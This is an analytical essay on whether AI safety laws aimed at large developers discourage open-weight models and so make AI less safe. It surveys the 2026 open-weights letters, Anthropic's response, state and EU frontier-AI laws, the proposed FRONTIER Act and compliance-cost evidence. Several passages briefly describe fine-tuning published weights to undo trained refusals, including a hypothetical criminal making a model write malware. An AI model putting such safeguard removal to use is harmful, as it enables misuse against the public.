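# Do safety rules for large AI developers make AI less safe? The case for open development and the evidence

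## What is the argument that rules for large developers make AI less safe?

Safety laws for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) put most of their duties on a few large developers, defined by their revenue, their spending or the computing power they use to train a model. Critics, including AI researchers, startup founders and venture capitalists, argue that these laws make AI less safe because they discourage companies from publishing their models. The critics say AI is safer when many people outside those companies can examine and improve it. Their opponents answer that once a company has published a model, anyone can remove its safeguards, nobody can monitor what people do with it, and the company cannot take it back.

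The dispute centres on a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model through an app or a paid interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In the strict sense, an "open-source model" is one whose developer also releases the code and enough about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* explains that open-weight releases often lack the code and this information. Many people in this debate still use "open source" for both.

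Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records. Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals the developer trained into the model. Those refusals are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards, such as monitoring users, run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy works without them.

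### The argument in steps

Critics seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. Safety rules raise the cost of building or releasing capable models.
2. Fewer organisations therefore build such models or release them.
3. Fewer outsiders can study the models and repair their faults.
4. Models end up less safe than they would have been without the rules.

Any of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right. A rule may cost money without changing any company's decisions. A company may withhold its weights for reasons unrelated to the law. Outside researchers may be able to do most of their work on models that remain available, and the faults they find may matter less than the misuse that a release permits. Evidence for one step therefore does little to support the next. Critics have tended to argue for the steps they know best, with investors and startups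 focusing on cost and competition, and researchers on outside scrutiny.

### How a law that exempts small developers could still deter them

Most of these laws exempt small developers, so it is puzzling how compliance costs could deter an exempt startup. The laws could still deter it in at least four ways.

Small developers may depend on weights that large ones publish. Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at perhaps $100 million. Few startups can spend that much, so many build on somebody else's model. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for American startups, cited a survey of founders with ties to the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports this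 figure but notes that it comes from the association and has not been independently verified. If a law led large companies to stop publishing weights, these startups would lose a supplier even though the law didn't apply to them.

It is less clear that laws are the reason weights stay private. The leading laboratories do not release even their older models, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes this partly to fear of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. That commercial motive would remain even if every safety law were repealed. The institute also describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. A startup that lost its American supplier might therefore keep building with Chinese models, unless the government blocked those too.

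A startup may also fear the rules it will face if it succeeds. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, claims that large companies can safely praise openness because they know the rules will start to bind an open model once it "becomes a competitive threat". If so, the exemption does little to reassure an ambitious company, because its founders and investors plan for the day it outgrows the exemption. One would then expect to find companies keeping their models or revenue just below a legal threshold, or investors lowering their valuations of companies that come close to it. a16z's partners give no example of either.

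Legal uncertainty could deter people who are exempt. A volunteer who fine-tunes a published model and shares the result may not know whether the law now treats them as its developer, and may have no lawyer to ask. Howard quotes the policy analyst Alex Engler, who warned that a draft of the European Union's AI Act could create "a convoluted set of requirements that endangers open-source AI contributors". How far this worry still applies depends on the text that legislators adopted.

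The remaining possibility is that rules make AI less safe by concentrating the market. Howard describes a feedback loop in which people with full access to the best models use them to build better ones, pull further ahead, and leave everyone else reliant on a few companies with a strong profit motive to take risks. But a duty that falls only on large companies should, by itself, help their smaller rivals. It favours the large companies only if it also hinders newcomers. The licences Howard had in mind would do that, because a new company would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones. A duty to publish a safety plan is a much lower barrier.

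### Three meanings of "safer"

The argument concludes that models become "less safe", but people on the two sides often mean different things by "safe". Sometimes they mean that a model behaves well as released, refusing dangerous requests and having few hidden faults. Sometimes they mean that it is hard to misuse, so that even a determined person seeking harmful help will fail. And sometimes they mean that total risk in the world falls, counting everyone who uses the model, for attack or for defence, and what those people could have done without it.

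A single release can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a coding model that refuses to write malware. University researchers study the model and find that it often produces code with a certain security flaw. The company fixes the problem, and the next version behaves better as released than it would have without the outside research. Meanwhile, a criminal fine-tunes a copy until it writes malware on request, which he could not have done if the company had kept the weights private. Whether total risk has risen or fallen depends on how many insecure programs the fix prevented, how much damage the criminal does, and whether he could have found the same help elsewhere.

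Howard accepts much of this. He writes that even an open model trained in the same way on the same data as an approved closed one "can still never provide the same safety guarantees", because anyone can fine-tune it for a new purpose. He still favours openness because he is concerned with total risk and believes that most people would use powerful models "to create, and to protect". A supporter of openness can therefore accept that published weights are easier to misuse and still argue that openness lowers total risk. Equally, a long list of faults that outsiders have found in open models would not show whether openness raises or lowers total risk.

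### From licensing to "little tech"

Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, published his essay in July 2023. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licences to deploy or even develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

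Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the public away from the weights and allow only a narrow service built on them. People inside the companies would still have full access, and their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI became more powerful. Others would then try to get the weights through theft, blackmail or bribery, or would pay to train their own models. Howard feared that a handful of groups would become more powerful than any state, and that the public would have no means to defend itself. He thought that governments could stop people from training models in secret only by policing personal computers, because volunteers can pool ordinary graphics cards over the internet.

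Howard proposed that governments regulate uses of AI instead. People who cause harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He also welcomed rules requiring developers to publish information about their data and models. A law that mainly requires large developers to disclose information is therefore closer to what he recommended than to what he attacked, so his essay is weak evidence against such a law.

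Part of Howard's case is also out of date. He argued that there was time to wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. He also said that the best open models of 2023 were not as good as GPT-4. By October 2026, open models trailed closed ones by only about four months on average, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This makes them far more useful to outside researchers than the open models of 2023 were, and more useful to attackers too.

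The "little tech" case, as a16z calls it, came from investors. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, two people at the firm objected to the AI Safety and Security Board that the US Department of Homeland Security had announced in April 2024. None of the board's 22 members represented a startup. The two wrote that the true purpose of AI regulation was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". They compared it to Microsoft's campaign against the free operating system Linux, which Steve Ballmer, then the company's chief executive, had called "a cancer". They wrote much more about who profits from rules than about how openness makes a model safer, and they did not estimate the cost of compliance. Their firm has a financial stake in the debate because it invests in startups, and cheap open models lower a startup's costs.

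### The letter of 24 July 2026

The argument gained many more supporters in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling it from an Anthropic model, and there were reports that officials might cut off American access to Chinese open-weight models.

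Startups responded first. On 22 July nearly 200 of them, organised by the Little Tech Association, asked the administration to use targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted American developers to stay free to publish weights unless the government could show that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower measures would not be enough. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies shut down at once and would be "great for Anthropic". Anonymous sources told Politico that officials had not seriously considered an outright ban. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* relays both the sources' account and Doshi's remarks from Politico.

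Two days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a second letter on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatures. Much of the text concerns prices, competition and American leadership. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights allow a broad community of researchers to examine a model's behaviour, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, much as programmers have done with open-source software. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. In their view, openness could prove to be among the main ways of making AI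 safe and secure.

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This concession weakens the comparison with software. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, people who want protection can install the corrected version, but releasing a corrected model doesn't affect the copies that others have deliberately altered.

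The letter offers no study or figures to support its safety claims, and it does not discuss laws that apply to developers based on their size. The signatories oppose a prohibition and "premature restrictions on open models". They ask Washington to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. The letter therefore supports the later steps of the argument, in which outside scrutiny makes models safer. A ban on open weights would reduce that scrutiny, but the letter does not address whether a reporting duty for large developers would also reduce it.

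The original 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Y Combinator, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Andreessen Horowitz, whose op-ed had cited Microsoft's campaign against Linux as a warning. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 a day later, including Amazon and SpaceX. By then the dispute no longer divided small companies from large ones.

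Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Open models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading AI companies, as The Straits Times points out in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can sell access to open models that other firms paid to train. Startups get cheaper models and the freedom to change supplier, which also benefits their investors. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), cites his organisation's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue, and he calls that gap "the prize". Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since both sell access to closed models.

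### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which develops the closed model Claude, did not sign. Its absence led critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post titled *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

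Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second concern is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models' own aims will go wrong. Here he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He doesn't expect a ban on their use by American businesses to help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asks for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

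Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite "at least as likely". Apart from an argument about biological weapons, he offers little more evidence for that judgement than the signatories offer for theirs. He says tests before release should decide the matter.

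Krikorian raises a different objection to Amodei's testimony to Congress three years earlier that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian argues that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is a fair point about weights already in circulation, but it is weaker for a capable model available only through a paid interface, because anyone who wants to misuse that model must either become a customer or steal it.

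The US government has so far sided with the signatories. In August the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). By November officials had still not restricted Chinese open-weight models. They were considering a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

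Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, documents the company's own commercial interest. According to TechCentral.ie, the prospectus attributes "substantially all of our revenue" to the company's AI tools and warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

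Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and denies that this was ever his goal. The measures he does support would also affect competition. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow the Chinese companies whose open models undercut Claude on price, while mandatory tests would impose costs on both Anthropic and its rivals.

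## Which developers do AI safety laws bind, and what must they do?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that put special duties on developers of advanced AI models. The three state laws bind only companies that train the very largest models. The EU's rules start at a far lower level of training compute and apply regardless of revenue, so they cover more developers. None of the four laws bans open weights, and a person who fine-tunes a published model will almost never have any duties under them.

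Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more models each year.

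### The three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the model for the other two. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

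Every frontier developer has a few light duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report giving the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

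A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find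 in much the same form elsewhere, so it already includes a version of the marginal-risk argument that supporters of open weights make.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow that framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer also breaks the law if it fails to publish its report, but SB 53 does not subject it to this penalty.

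New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She later signed amendments that closely aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new state office and share its running costs. Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

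Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and penalties as New York's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits, and Illinois' begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

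California's and New York's laws don't exempt open-weight models or add special duties for them. Both define deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights as well as selling access. The developer must provide the same report either way. It has to describe how it secures weights only while they are unreleased, and it doesn't have to monitor people who download the model or be able to recall it.

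Under both laws, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can share an unreleased model with independent testers before it publishes a report. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, giving access mainly for research does not count as deployment either.

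### The bill California rejected

Much of the fear that safety laws threaten open-weight models dates from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely.

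Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the altered copy counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to harm the derivative might cause. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to guard against changes made by other people. The shutdown duty, however, covered only copies the developer controlled.

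SB 1047 is the strongest example of a safety bill that could have discouraged open release, but it never became law. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, replaced the cost test with a revenue test, and dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes Newsom's point about small models, saying that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need further legislation.

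### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and applies the rules whatever the developer's revenue.

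EU law gives providers four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators, although the EU's training-data summary is also public.

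Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, the documentation for regulators and the information for other companies. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. It does not have to publish the training data, so the EU's definition of "open source" is looser than the strict one, and many open-weight models can qualify. A provider does not qualify if it charges for the model, or if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very many users.

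The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk, though its provider can contest this and the Commission can designate models trained with less compute. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

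These duties apply equally to open and closed models, but an open-weight developer may find them harder to meet because it cannot monitor users. It has to rely on safeguards inside the model or show that the model is not dangerous enough to need more. Of current laws, this one is the most likely to make a large company hesitate to publish a model's weights.

The EU can also treat someone who modifies a model as its provider. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff for the modification's compute at one third of what it took to train the original model, or one third of the relevant threshold if the modifier doesn't know that figure. The new provider only has to document the modification.

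| Law | Developers bound | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Release report; incident reports in 15 days; safety framework for large developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only | No exemption and no extra duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours and registration of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No exemption and no extra duties |
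| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar, with registration and, from 2028, annual audits of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | Largely follows California and New York |
| EU AI Act | Above about 10^23 FLOP; heavier duties above 10^25; no revenue test | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; testing and risk reduction above 10^25 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partial exemption, lost if the model poses systemic risk |

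### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of the state system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Its sponsors may still redraft it, so the details here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

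The bill has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an independent auditor every year.
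- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire a federally licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to report on its safety measures at least every six months.

An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while an assessor judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law requires such a judgement.

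The bill would also cover some companies that the states treat as small. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could have annual revenue of $20 million, far below the states' $500 million threshold, and still enter the large tier through its spending. A typical startup will never spend $1 billion in three years. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and would apply to every frontier developer, unlike California's. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

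Open-weight models are not exempt. Releasing a model's weights counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that has sold access to a model for months might therefore have to publish a second report before releasing the weights.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order. The order would normally cover fine-tuned versions too, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights, so it could stop a company from distributing an open-weight model without stopping others from using it.

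In return for these duties, the bill would bar states from imposing their own on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause covers. Developers would then follow one set of rules on catastrophic risk instead of three. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

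### Would there be enough assessors?

Licensed assessors could be scarce under the bill. They must be independent of the AI industry, but they need staff who understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work in that industry. If only two or three organisations obtained licences, the biggest companies could book them first and pay the most. A newer competitor might then be unable to comply, however safe its models were. Nobody can measure any shortage yet, because the licensing system does not exist.

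Several provisions of the bill would ease a shortage of assessors. Developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with capacity to take a client. Assessors could subcontract specialised work. They would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct, which may persuade more organisations to apply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of assessors, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

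One assessor with room for one client is enough to start the compliance period for every very large developer. A company that enters the tier later gets only 90 days, while its established rivals had a year. The verification rules don't extend the deadline for a company that looks for an assessor and can't find one.

Even so, a company affected by this shortage would have more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it would hardly be a startup. The annual audits in the large tier are more relevant to concerns about smaller rivals. Those auditors need no licence, which should widen the supply, but they must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety and no financial tie to the client. The audit deadline applies even if no qualified auditors are available, and the Government Accountability Office's yearly report would cover only licensed assessors.

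### Three models under the laws

A rough formula shows where a model falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those "active" parameters count.

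Suppose a startup with $5 million in annual revenue trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares this model with two larger ones.

| Model | Training compute | Assumed developer | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $5 million annual revenue | No duties | Just below the general-purpose line | No duties |
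| 50 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 billion annual revenue | No duties | Basic duties, reduced if open source | No duties |
| 300 billion active parameters, 60 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $300 million annual revenue; $1.5 billion spent on AI in three years | Release report and incident reports | Full systemic-risk duties, open or closed | Large tier: framework, audit and registration |

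The company with the 50-billion-parameter model has no duties under the state laws despite its $2 billion in revenue, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. If the company publishes the weights under a suitable licence, its EU duties are reduced to having a copyright policy and providing a summary of its training data.

California and New York would treat the developer of the 300-billion-parameter model as a smaller frontier developer and could not fine it under their frontier laws for missing a report, but the FRONTIER Act would place the same company in its large tier. If its revenue doubled to $600 million, it would also need a safety framework in all three states and an annual audit in Illinois. Investors in ambitious startups say they fear this kind of jump in obligations, although whether companies actually hold back because of it is an empirical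 question.

A developer could also stay below the compute threshold by training slightly less. With 55 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion, the same model would take 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fall outside every American law in the table. The developer's later fine-tuning of the model counts towards the total, so it would have only about 10^24 FLOP left for that.

Suppose a volunteer downloads the startup's 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. This takes 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the compute used in the original training. The total barely changes, so the model stays below every American threshold. Even if the Commission considered the original model general-purpose, the volunteer would become a provider only by using more than 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take more than 660 billion tokens. The volunteer would still have to obey ordinary law, and the AI Act's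 separate rules on risky uses would apply if the model were used in, say, a hiring tool. But under the final rules, Alex Engler's warning about open-source contributors does not apply to a hobbyist like this one.

The 300-billion-parameter model is already above 10^26 FLOP, so it is less clear whether the volunteer becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning it. California and New York count only someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which excludes the volunteer, who has used almost none of it. The FRONTIER Act instead covers anyone who has "trained" a frontier model, and it counts the original training run towards the model's total. A cautious lawyer could therefore worry that the volunteer owes a release report and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and adding California's phrase would remove the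 doubt.

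## Do safety rules keep small developers out of safety research?

Current safety laws probably keep few small developers out of safety research. Most small developers have few or no duties under them, and the companies with the heaviest duties can easily afford to comply. Regulation can drive small companies out of a market, but the best evidence of this comes from a privacy law that applies to companies of every size. The price of computing power and the conditions AI companies place on using their models are more direct obstacles to outside researchers.

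### What compliance costs

Arguments about the cost of the EU's AI Act often include two figures, €400,000 for a single product and 17% on top of development costs. Both appear in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the Act. According to the legal-news service DataGuidance, the 17% comes from a study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission in April 2021. The €400,000 is the Center for Data Innovation's reading of CEPS's work, and CEPS (2021) rejected that reading.

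CEPS had estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the written procedures for how it designs, tests and corrects a product. Maintenance would cost another €71,400 a year. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is presumably the source of the disputed figure. CEPS pointed out that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system already, and that only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, need one. The figure therefore doesn't apply to a startup that only publishes a model, or to a volunteer who fine-tunes one. Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes in *AI Act* that the Commission concluded in its own 2021 assessment that the Act would not affect most small and medium-sized companies.

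The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant because it covers developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for these models, costed a draft from the European Parliament that applied to open-source models too. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, to test each model. It added the price of an outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Adding up those components gives the following totals:

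| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70% higher, so compliance is a much heavier burden on small projects. If a university group spent €5 million on a model and had to spend the same €820,000 on compliance, its budget would rise by about a sixth. However, under the final Act, the most expensive duties, such as testing for systemic risks, normally start only at 10^25 FLOP, so the group would not have to meet them.

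The percentages in the table are probably too low, because The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. The same compliance cost would be about 1% of the roughly $100 million that Howard gave as the cost of training GPT-4. That is still unlikely to determine whether a company builds a model.

Estimates for the American laws are cruder. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, got these numbers by asking several chatbots to read it and estimate the hours. At the time, the bill required regular outside audits, which the amended law does not. Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, would cost about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, a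 rate for lawyers that Rinehart quotes elsewhere from a Californian cost study. That is less than 0.06% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's main duties begin.

Official estimates may be no more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a reporting rule for advanced AI that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it, or 333 hours each. Three industry groups replied that this was far too low. Rinehart's chatbots gave estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, one below the official figure and two above it. But even at ten times the official figure, each company would need only about two full-time employees to comply.

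Universities are unlikely to face these costs either. California's law lacks New York's exemption for universities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, but it would cover a university only if the university trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society estimates that this takes an investment of about €2 billion.

### Do companies stay small to avoid the rules?

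A startup with no duties today may still hold back if it expects heavy ones later. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied this behaviour in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, using data from 1995 to 2007. Some firms that would otherwise grow slightly past 50 employees stay just below it, and the number that do so indicates how much firms will give up to avoid the rules. The paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in the main scenario, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

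An earlier version of the paper also found that workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms were the main winners. A size threshold can therefore discourage growth and still help small firms compete, which counts against critics' argument that such rules protect the biggest companies.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how the same French threshold affects research. The share of firms that innovate fell sharply just below 50 employees, and firms of that size also produced fewer inventions in response to new demand. A firm with 48 employees has less reason to improve its product if success would mean hiring past the threshold. According to a Cato Institute research brief, the harm was confined to patents for small improvements. A firm willing to cross the threshold has reason to try for an invention that will take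 it well past 50 employees.

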